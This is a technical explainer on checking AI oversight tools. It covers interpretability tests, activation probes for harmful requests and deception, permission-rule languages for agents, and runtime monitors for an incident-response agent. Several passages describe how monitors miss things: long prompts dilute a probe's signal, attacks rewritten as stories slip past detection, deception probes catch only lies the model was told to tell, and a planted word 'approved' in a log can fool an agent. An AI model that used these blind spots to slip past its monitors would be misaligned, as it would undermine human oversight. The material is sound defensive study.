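The first network outputs "true". In the second, A outputs "false" because 9 is above 3, and B also outputs "false", so the network's final output is wrong.

Researchers repeat this many times and compare the scrubbed network's performance with the original's. If every number from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the first network stays at 100 per cent accuracy and the second falls to 85.6 per cent. The second network is wrong when the input from step 2 relies on A alone (24 per cent of rounds) and the random second number in step 3 is above 3 (60 per cent of those rounds). Its error rate is therefore 0.24 × 0.60 = 14.4 per cent.

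Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial hypotheses preserved 88 and 84 per cent of its performance, and a more detailed hypothesis that combined them preserved 72 per cent. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of how "induction heads" continue a pattern from earlier in the text preserved 35 per cent, and a revised account with more pathways preserved 86 per cent.

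A good causal scrubbing score doesn't prove the hypothesis. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it may accept an explanation that omits a component that works against the right answer. Poor scores may have discouraged people from using it. In a later comment on the post, one of the method's developers wrote that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. Another researcher replied that people had used the method with decent success on very small models.

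### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Much of the research on criteria for a mechanism concerns one sentence pattern, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, an old language model, gets 79.7 per cent of examples right on the version of this task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains the model's behaviour with a circuit, a set of components that carry out a task together. The circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 main classes. Some heads supply the right name, while others suppress the wrong one.

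They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone behaves like the whole model on this task. To test this, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with averages.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes every component that contributes to the task, including backups.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no component that the task doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues report that the results support their explanation but also reveal gaps in it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two of these circuits were far from minimal, since removing 20 per cent of their connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

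All three criteria depend on which inputs researchers choose. If they tested the second toy network only on inputs whose second number is 3 or less, it would pass causal scrubbing with 100 per cent, even though the hypothesis about A would still be wrong.

The same problem occurs with the sentences about John and Mary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on different variants of the task. An automatic method found one circuit using sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because this circuit did poorly even on the sentences used to find it, its scores are weak evidence about the one that Wang and colleagues built by hand. But they are a reason to ask for results on several variants before accepting that a circuit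 "identifies the recipient".

### When several explanations pass

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that the tests for mechanisms don't identify a single explanation in this sense. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also got perfect scores on swap tests like those above, and one algorithm could match several parts of the same network equally well.

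Explanations can still be useful despite this. In the theory set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a good explanation is a faithful simplification of the network's low-level details, and a complicated object can have more than one. This becomes a problem when two explanations fit all the tests but make different predictions about new inputs.

In the incident-response agent, a component might detect a valid approval for the current incident, or it might just detect the word "approved" anywhere in the last few messages. If every test that contains the word also contains a valid approval, the results will fit both explanations. The component would respond differently under the two explanations if an attacker planted the word in a log file, so the vendor needs to test that case.

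### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*). They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks, which make up a large part of an ordinary language model. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

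There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the computation needed grows rapidly with input length. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out the mechanism. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight.

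Knowing how a model works reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on a sequence that mixes those numbers. The proof assumes that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover behaves as badly as possible, while an ordinary patching experiment replaces such parts with typical values.

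The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of it, with the best approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further | 2 million | 28.3% |

Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent, which is useless. The models were equally accurate throughout. The guarantees were weaker because the shorter proofs used simplifications that matched the models less closely, so they had to allow for the largest error that mismatch could cause.

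Small errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. In practice, the errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out. Unless researchers can explain why, they have to assume in the proof that the errors add up in the worst possible way, and even small errors can then make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues expect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel out.

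They also tested the approach on 604 more models with different input lengths, but the task was still to find the largest number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method. It recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Nobody appears to have published a useful bound of this kind for a language model as large as the ones companies deploy.

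### How a probe monitors activations

"We monitor the model's internals" usually means that a vendor uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the scores. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ:

s = (1/n) × ( w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ )

p = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(s + b) )

Each x is a list of numbers from one layer of the model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight in w and adds up the results. It then adds b to the average s and converts the result into a number p between 0 and 1. With two numbers per token, weights (2, −1) and b = −1, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) score 2, −1 and 3. Their average is 1.33, and adding b gives 0.33, so p is about 0.58. The probe raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold. Choosing that threshold involves the same base-rate problem as it does for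 any other learned monitor.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and save the activations. An algorithm then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log p for each harmful text and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one. The model doesn't change. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

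In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them under other conditions. The table compares two of these probes with a language model that judges the same prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
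|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with average score | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short stretch | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack. In these prompts, the researchers had hidden a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code, so averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal. The second probe solves this problem by scoring ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest score, but it still missed 42 per cent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A vendor that quotes only the first column would hide the biggest differences between the detectors.

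A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained "deception" probes on answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave after being told to be honest or to lie. He measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Every probe reached at least 0.998 on the kind of data it was trained on.

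When Kumar tested these probes on two other kinds of deception, role-play and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe, they scored from 0.147 to 0.753. At 0.147, a probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. Changes of style, such as asking the model to talk like a pirate, reduced the largest model's probe to chance. Training on several styles brought its average score back to 0.983 on styles it hadn't seen, so the narrow training data had caused much of that sensitivity to style.

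In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples almost the same as real lies. As Kumar says, the probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or just the instruction to deceive in the prompt. They might not detect a model that lies without being told to.

### Whether the model uses what a probe detects

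A successful probe shows that someone can decode a piece of information from the activations. The model may not use that information for the task, or it may use another copy of it. To find out, researchers have to change the part of the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a large set of such tests on Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use for flexible reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside this set. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

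To find these representations, they measure how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ affects the model's final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual output step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The J-lens associates each word with a direction in the activations, and combinations of a few such directions make up what they call the J-space.

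One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

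Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8" by comparing swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the middle step took effect at earlier layers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found directions for various concepts without using the J-lens, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variation. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect.

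| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item (new item among top five outputs) | Answering a two-step question (new answer in first place) |
|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The second column is probably the better evidence, because the effect on reasoning was less predictable. Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from effects on what the model says, so, as they point out, some connection with naming things was to be expected.

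Another experiment tested whether a model uses information that can be decoded from it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all these tasks. A probe for the language would have worked in each of them, although the continuation didn't depend on what the probe detected.

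A monitor of this kind may also find no sign of a concept when the model is using the information in another form. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count.

There are other reasons for caution. In a broader test that swapped countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps failed more often where the J-lens had detected the original concept only weakly. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss a concept such as "approval for a different incident". Anthropic carried out the work on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example on an open model,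 but it does not independently repeat the main experiments.

### Questions to ask about a claimed mechanism

- **Which inputs?** Ask for the actual prompts, including the variants on which the explanation failed. For the approval mechanism, they should include a withdrawn approval, an approval for another incident and a false one in a log file. If the vendor found the mechanism on short prompts, ask whether it also tested the long records that the agent reads during an outage.
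- **Which intervention?** If the vendor only trained a probe, it has shown that the information is present. If it replaced activations, ask what it replaced them with and in which direction.
- **What share of the behaviour does it explain?** Ask how often the intervention had the predicted effect, and how much of the model's performance the proposed mechanism preserves on its own. If removing the signal stops 70 per cent of repairs, the agent has some other route to the remaining 30 per cent.
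- **Which rival explanation did the test exclude?** The vendor should name at least one and describe an input on which the two explanations predict different behaviour. For the approval mechanism, the obvious rival is that the model reacts to the word "approved".

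## Writing an agent's permissions in a form other tools can read

Even if a model has a reliable internal mechanism for recognising approvals, the company still has to write its approval rule in a language that lets software enforce it. It will often need the rule in more than one tool. For example, a checkpoint might block unapproved repairs as they happen, while an auditor runs last month's logs through a separate monitor. If the tools use different languages, someone has to translate the rule, and the two versions may give different results for the same run.

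Suppose the company now wants to extend the rule so that the agent may restart a server only if someone approved changes for that incident in the past 24 hours and nobody has withdrawn the approval since.

### The approval rule in five languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a rule language for agents. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and what to do if they all hold. A basic approval rule might read:

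```
rule @approved_restart
trigger restart
check
  !has_current_approval
enforce
  stop
end
```

Instead of `stop`, the rule could contain an instruction to ask the user, have the language model re-examine its plan, or run a different action. Someone has to write the function `has_current_approval` separately, for instance in Python. Another tool couldn't determine from the lines above whether a withdrawn approval counts, because that is defined only in the function.

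Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe policies that list the tool calls an agent may make. In their notation, the rule is:

`allow restart when { incident == "A" }, fallback return "No approval"`

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the proposed call, so the rule has to name incident A, and an approval for incident B requires a new policy.

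Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, are general languages for access policies. In Cedar, the rule might read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"incident-response",
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource
) when {
  context.approvedIncidents.contains(context.incident)
};
```

Cedar does not store earlier requests, so the software that requests a decision has to supply the `approvedIncidents` list. A Rego version would be similar, although Rego can also read the approvals from data loaded into the policy engine.

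Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits to the kind of formula behind the approval monitor, so it can state the full rule in one line:

always ∀i ( Restart(i) → ( ¬Withdraw(i) since≤24h Approve(i) ) )

Finally, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, divide a rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent:

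- Assumption: the approval register supplies valid records.
- Guarantee: G ( Call(restart) → Match(incident, approved_incident) )

G means "always", and `Match` compares the call's incident number with a value the monitor has stored. If the monitor stores only one approved incident, an approval for incident B overwrites the one for incident A, and the monitor blocks an approved restart for A. Their software turns each contract into an automaton that can either block live actions or score recorded runs, so the company and its auditor could use the same contract.

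Colang, the language of NeMo Guardrails, describes the steps of a conversation. A Colang script could ask for an approval number and call a function that looks it up, but the function would contain most of the rule. A prose instruction can state the whole rule in a sentence, but two models may interpret it differently.

### What each language can express

The table shows what someone can write in the rule itself and what has to come from elsewhere.

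| Language | Earlier events | Time limits | Quantities | Link to the same incident | Meaning of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | In separate code | In separate code | In separate code | In separate code | Only if the code calls a model |
| Progent | By changing the policy | By changing the policy | Within one call | By naming the incident | No, only patterns |
| Cedar and Rego | If supplied as data | If supplied with times | If supplied as data | Yes | No, only patterns |
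| Metric first-order temporal logic | Yes | Yes | Depends on the monitor | Yes | No |
| Contracts | Yes | In numbers of actions | Yes, with counters | Through stored values | No, only patterns |
| Prose | A model interprets it | A model interprets it | A model interprets it | A model interprets it | A model interprets it |

The formats differ in how they handle numerical limits. Progent can limit a single call to ten servers, but a fixed policy can't add up the servers affected by several calls. A contract can include a counter, such as "at most three calls to `restart` in this session". Some monitors for first-order temporal rules can test only whether two values are equal, so they can't check either limit directly.

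The last column reflects the same limit that stops a rule-derived monitor from detecting a reworded password. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests a small default set of AgentSpec rules on failures such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal. The rules were poorly suited to those failures because they checked for deleted files, data sent to a website and access to system files.

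### Whether AgentSpec and Progent use history

In October 2026, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues described AgentSpec and Progent as "per-call policy layers" in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. They say that such tools cannot detect a violation that appears only across several calls. If they are right, neither tool could enforce an approval rule that depends on earlier events.

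The claim is too strong for AgentSpec. The language has no operators for order or time, but its formal definition gives each condition the user's request and the whole run so far. The functions that a language model writes for AgentSpec receive the same information, although Wang and colleagues say that a condition on an action needs only the current state and the proposed action. In one of their robot examples, the planned step is just `pour`, so AgentSpec has to get the target from the current state or an earlier step to stop the robot pouring water on a laptop. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* also received the preceding steps. AgentSpec can therefore enforce the approval rule if someone writes a function that searches the history.

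Progent checks each tool call separately, but the policy can change between calls. After a tool returns a result, a language model may propose a new policy. A solver then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs explicit approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically.

When a manager approves changes for incident A, the new permission to restart its server is therefore an expansion, and someone or something has to confirm it, most obviously a program that reads the approval register. Removing the permission after the approval is withdrawn needs no confirmation, but the language model has to propose the removal. The model considers an update only after the agent has called a tool, and it first decides whether an update might be needed without seeing the call's result. If no call reveals the withdrawal, the old permission stays in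 force.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and accepted every proposed expansion of the policy. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent. With only the initial policy for each task, it was 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection on this benchmark came from a fixed list of permitted calls. The test therefore gives little evidence about rules like the approval rule, where the permitted calls change during the task.

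### A rule that first-order temporal logic cannot state

A translation can fail because the new language has no way to state the rule. This difference in expressive power affects even the richest language in the table.

Suppose the company requires that no report containing a secret be stored where it could reach an outside server. The agent can open links between servers, so a report might escape through a chain of them. If x is the server that holds the report, first-order logic can describe an escape through one link or two:

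- ∃y ( Link(x, y) ∧ Outside(y) )
- ∃y ∃z ( Link(x, y) ∧ Link(y, z) ∧ Outside(z) )

Each additional link needs a longer formula, and no single formula covers chains of every length. Kekatos and colleagues apply this known limit to metric first-order temporal logic, whose time operators don't help because they compare different moments, while the whole chain can exist at one moment. They conclude that no fixed formula in this logic can detect every breach of such a containment rule when the network can be any size.

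Kekatos and colleagues admit that their result has little practical effect when the number of servers is known. With 20 servers, including the outside ones, a chain that never revisits a server has at most 19 links, so a long formula can cover every such chain. They put more weight on links changing during a run, because a formula that lists today's routes becomes wrong when the agent opens a new link. But they also acknowledge that a formula that looks up the current links and allows for chains of up to 19 links stays correct until the company adds another server.

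The limit doesn't apply to every rule language. Rego's built-in function `graph.reachable` follows chains of any length. Kekatos and colleagues use a separate program alongside the temporal monitor to work out what can reach what. Using a separate program seems better than maintaining a very long formula, although their proof doesn't show that one is necessary for a company with a fixed number of servers.

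### When similar rules mean different things

Two languages may both be able to express a rule but give similar-looking text different meanings. This difference in semantics can be harder to notice than a missing feature, because both tools accept the rule and return verdicts.

For example, Progent and AgentSpec have different defaults. If the company deletes the approval rule, the agent can't restart anything under Progent but can restart everything under AgentSpec.

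AgentSpec's conditions describe when to intervene, while Cedar's `permit` conditions describe when to allow a request. Suppose a restart needs an approval that is current and less than 24 hours old. AgentSpec has to stop the restart if either condition fails, but its grammar joins conditions only with "and", so a correct translation needs two rules, one for each failure. A single rule containing both failures would stop the restart only when both conditions fail.

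Languages can also count events differently. One tool call may make several facts true at once, for instance that a file has moved and a link has opened. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor that treats these facts as successive events will distort its time limits without reporting an error. Under Ferrando's six-step limit on approvals, a restart on the fifth call after the approval is in time. But if each of the four calls in between produces two facts and the monitor counts each fact as a step, the restart becomes step nine, and the monitor refuses it.

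Missing information causes a similar problem. Kekatos and colleagues treat a condition about a missing object as false. An action that requires "this incident has an approval" is then refused, but a rule that blocks reports when "this report is in a forbidden place" is true does not apply. Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, so a broken `permit` rule can't grant access, but a broken `forbid` rule can allow a request it was meant to block.

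Contracts can also assign blame differently from temporal formulas. Suppose the approval register fails permanently and the agent then restarts a server without approval. Because the assumption has failed, the contract monitor blocks the run in live use, and doesn't count the restart as the agent's violation when it scores a recorded run. The temporal formula contains no assumption, so the restart violates it.

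Even a single paper can define a term in two ways. The overview in *Progent* calls a policy change an expansion if the new set of permitted calls is "strictly larger". Replacing permission for incident A with permission for incident B is not an expansion by that definition, but it is by the paper's formal definition, because the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked. The published algorithm uses the formal definition, but a programmer who worked from the overview could build a tool that makes this replacement automatically.

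### How VNN-LIB gained a grammar and semantics

Researchers who verify neural networks had the same problem with VNN-LIB, a format for specifying what a verifier should prove about a network. Their annual competition has used it since 2021. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input fits the description.

Version 1.0 borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, an established format for logic solvers. By convention, names beginning with X referred to a network's inputs and names beginning with Y to its outputs. But version 1.0 had no formal grammar, type system or semantics. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe the consequences:

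- Solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants of the format.
- A query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people merged them into one file, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed.
- A query could not specify whether the network used exact or rounded numbers, so a solver could prove something about the wrong kind of arithmetic.
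- Nobody could formally prove that a solver handled queries correctly, because no definition said exactly what a query meant.

Roy and colleagues couldn't simply copy SMT-LIB's solution, because an SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, while a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file, normally in the ONNX format. ONNX has no formal semantics, and it keeps changing. They therefore listed the information VNN-LIB needs about any network format, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. They call this list a network theory. When ONNX changes, someone can update the description of ONNX without changing VNN-LIB.

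Version 2.0 defines the grammar, types and semantics. Here is the earlier question about the small network that decides whether a repair needs a second approval, without the line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network repair
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
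```

The last line specifies an output of 0 or less, which would let the agent skip the second approval. `real` lets the solver treat the numbers as exact, even though the deployed network rounds them. With `float32`, the query is about arithmetic with 32-bit rounded numbers.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs. This is good evidence that the grammar, types and semantics are consistent with one another. It also gives people the definitions they would need to prove a solver correct, though it doesn't show that any solver is correct.

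By July 2026, version 2.0 was widely but not universally adopted. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions, while four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The tools could handle most of the version 2.0 benchmarks, and switched to the 1.0 copy when a benchmark used something they didn't support. A tool's main-track results therefore don't show that it fully supported version 2.0.

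Tools differed in what they supported. PyRAT's developers had added support for queries with several inputs and networks. SobolBox's developer described it as accepting version 1.0. Agate could read version 2.0 queries, but its own parser didn't support strict inequalities such as "less than". Some of the old problem of incompatible variants remained, even though the new standard came with ready-made parsers. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 in the next competition.

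### Whether agent policies could follow the same route

VNN-LIB is good evidence that tools can remain incompatible even when they share a popular format, if nobody defines what the format means. Two parts of the solution would probably suit agent policies. A standard could separate the rule language from the description of each company's tools, much as VNN-LIB separates queries from ONNX. It could also require programs that read the rules to state which features they support. VNN-LIB 2.0 includes a standard command for this, so a solver can decline queries about several networks if it doesn't support them. Similarly, a monitor that can't handle time limits should reject the approval rule instead of ignoring the 24 hours.

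Agent policies are harder to standardise than neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function, so once people agree on the file and the arithmetic, they can agree on its output. Companies may reasonably disagree about which actions a word like "repairs" covers in a policy. VNN-LIB also had an annual competition whose organisers could choose the format, while companies that sell agents would need some other reason to adopt a common one.

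Some projects have made parts of their policies portable. Progent's policies use JSON Schema, an existing format for describing structured data, and Shi and colleagues used Progent with several agent frameworks. Xiao and colleagues keep their contracts in a library that agents doing the same kind of work can share.

Kekatos and colleagues convert every tool call into a common event format. Moving their system from medical evacuation to military supply took about 40 lines of new content, including a list that matched the new tools' names to standard operations. Those two settings had similar rules, so a company with different rules might need to add much more. Each of these projects also has its own rule language, so a policy from one still has to be translated before another can use it.

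### Choosing a format and testing a translation

A company can choose a format in four steps:

1. List every fact that the rule mentions and where the company records it. For the approval rule, these are the restart, the incident number, the approval, any withdrawal and the times.
2. Choose the simplest language that can state the rule from those records. If a register holds current approvals and their times, Cedar or Rego is enough. If only the event log shows what happened, use temporal logic or a contract. If a fact depends on the meaning of a text, a person or a learned model has to supply it.
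3. Find out what software can prove about policies in that language. A solver can compare two Progent policies over every possible call because their conditions are limited. No program can do this for all the Python functions that someone might use with AgentSpec.
4. Write down what happens when no rule applies or information is missing, and what counts as a step. These choices belong in the policy even if the language has no place for them.

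Simplicity matters because a more expressive language is usually harder to analyse. When a rule is first written in prose, a model that translates it into the permission language can change its meaning, as the studies reviewed by Dantas and colleagues show.

To test a translation, engineers can write short traces, decide the right outcome for each, and run both the original and the translation on them. The table shows this test for three versions of the full rule: the temporal formula above, the Cedar policy with a register that deletes withdrawn approvals but keeps old ones, and the faulty AgentSpec translation, which puts "no current approval" and "no approval in the past 24 hours" in one rule.

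| Trace | Right outcome | Temporal formula | Cedar | AgentSpec, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve A, restart for A | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Approve A, restart for B | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approve A, withdraw A, restart for A | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** |
| Approve A, wait 25 hours, restart for A | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** |
| Restart with no incident number | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse | Depends on the function |

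All three versions pass the first two tests, and each fails at least one of the others. The temporal formula fails the last test because `Restart(i)` needs an incident number. If the log converter drops a restart event that lacks one, the monitor never receives it. The engineers could have the converter write "none" as the incident, which has no approval. They could fix the Cedar version by supplying only approvals from the past 24 hours, and the AgentSpec version by splitting the rule in two.

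After these short tests, the engineers should replay recorded runs and compare the verdicts at every event. Two versions can both report a violation by the end of a run but disagree about which action caused it, and as live monitors they would then block different actions. Kekatos and colleagues made this kind of comparison between MonPoly and their own temporal monitor, and the two agreed at every time point.

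A replay can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal. If one version refuses the third action in a recorded run, the log still contains the fourth, which a live agent might not have taken. The replay can show that two translations disagree about the recorded events. To find out how the disagreement would affect the agent's work, the engineers have to run the agent again with each version in place.

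## Connecting monitors that use different inputs and verdicts

The company can leave each rule in the format that suits it and run several monitors side by side, instead of translating every rule into one language. Its approval monitor reads events such as "approve A" and returns satisfied, violated or undecided. Its learned filter reads the text of a report and returns a score such as 0.3. Before the agent can send a report, one program has to turn both results into a single decision.

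### From a tool call to a decision in AgenticRV

Ferrando built AgenticRV, the software behind his incident-response agent, to connect monitors of different kinds. If the agent proposes to send a report about incident B, AgenticRV goes through four steps:

1. An adapter, a small program attached to one part of the agent's software, records the request as an event in a common format. AgenticRV has adapters for LangGraph (a framework for building agents), MCP (a protocol for calling tools on other servers) and A2A (a protocol through which agents give each other tasks). Some adapters can hold the request until the monitors answer, while others only record that it happened.
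2. AgenticRV gives each monitor its own view of the event. It selects the fields that the monitor may see and converts them into the input that the monitor expects. The approval monitor might receive `report=true` for incident B, and the report monitor the destination and the text.
3. It translates each monitor's answer into permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
4. A decision policy combines the translated verdicts. Under the policy called deny-overrides, one rejection from a mandatory monitor blocks the request. Other policies require all monitors to agree or give some monitors priority.

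The policy may use only the translated verdicts and a few facts about each answer, such as whether it arrived in time. The company can therefore replace a monitor with one written in another language without changing the policy. But a new monitor that gives the same verdicts more slowly can change decisions if some of its answers miss the deadline.

Engineers still have to write much of the connecting code by hand. For the example agent, Ferrando wrote a 57-line function that converts events into true-or-false values and a 76-line wrapper for the temporal monitor. The application also needed its own code to validate approvals. In a test with monitors that did no real checking, the added delay was small. A tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 with eight.

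### When a view leaves out too much

The second step can remove information that a monitor needs. Let obs(σ) be the monitor's view of a history σ, and b(σ) the answer that σ deserves. The view is sufficient if, for all histories σ and σ′ that can occur:

obs(σ) = obs(σ′) → b(σ) = b(σ′)

A monitor can be correct only if any two histories that appear identical in its view require the same verdict. Suppose the view omits incident numbers, and a report is allowed only after an approval for the same incident. Then "approve A, report A" should be permitted and "approve A, report B" refused, but both appear as "approve, report", so no monitor using this view can get both right. The best it can do is refuse all ambiguous requests, which also blocks legitimate ones.

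Limited information can be enough for a monitor to reach its verdict. The approval monitor, for example, doesn't need the password a manager used to sign in if a trusted program has checked it and passes on the result. Withholding the password from the monitor leaves one fewer program that could leak it.

Dropping an irrelevant event can also change a verdict if the rule counts steps. Suppose a manager approves a repair, the agent runs diagnostics for six monitoring steps, and the agent then attempts the repair. The approval is seven steps old, so Ferrando's six-step limit forbids the repair. If someone removes the diagnostics from the monitor's view to save computing time, the approval is only one step old and the monitor permits the repair.

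### What Ferrando's experiments tested

In the main experiment, Ferrando connected two monitors to the incident-response agent. The first, an existing tool called Reelay, checked before each repair that the approval and checkpoint were recent enough. It also rejected any report the application had labelled secret. The second was an ordinary program that compared a report's destination with a list and searched the text for `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`. Seven scripted action sequences produced 34 tool decisions, 6 of them about unsafe requests.

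| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that ran | Unsafe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Reelay alone | 2 | 4 |
| The report monitor alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both together | 0 | 6 |

The monitors blocked none of the 28 safe requests. Used alone, Reelay let through a report to a forbidden destination. It also let through a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled harmless, because it received only the label, while the report monitor checked the text. Used alone, the report monitor let through one repair without approval and one with an expired approval. Either monitor could stop the remaining two unsafe requests, both secret reports.

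A second experiment tested the rule that each report needs an approval for its own incident. This rule spans two parts of the agent's software, because approvals went through LangGraph and reports through MCP. The experiment used seven more sequences, which contained eight reports, six of them unsafe. Both monitors ran every time, but Ferrando varied the information the temporal monitor received.

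| View of the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP, with incident numbers | 0 | 0 |
| LangGraph and MCP, without incident numbers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only, with incident numbers | 0 | 2 |

Without incident numbers, an approval for incident A let the agent send a report about incident B. When the monitor's input was limited to MCP messages, it never received an approval, so it refused every report. That gave it a score of zero unsafe reports, but switching off the reporting tool would have given the same score.

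Neither table gives a safety rate for real agents, because Ferrando wrote the action sequences in advance and no language model chose them. He also ran a small language model through four scenarios, once each, and the monitor blocked what it should have. Those four runs can show that the parts work together, but not how often a model would attempt something unsafe or how often the monitors would miss it.

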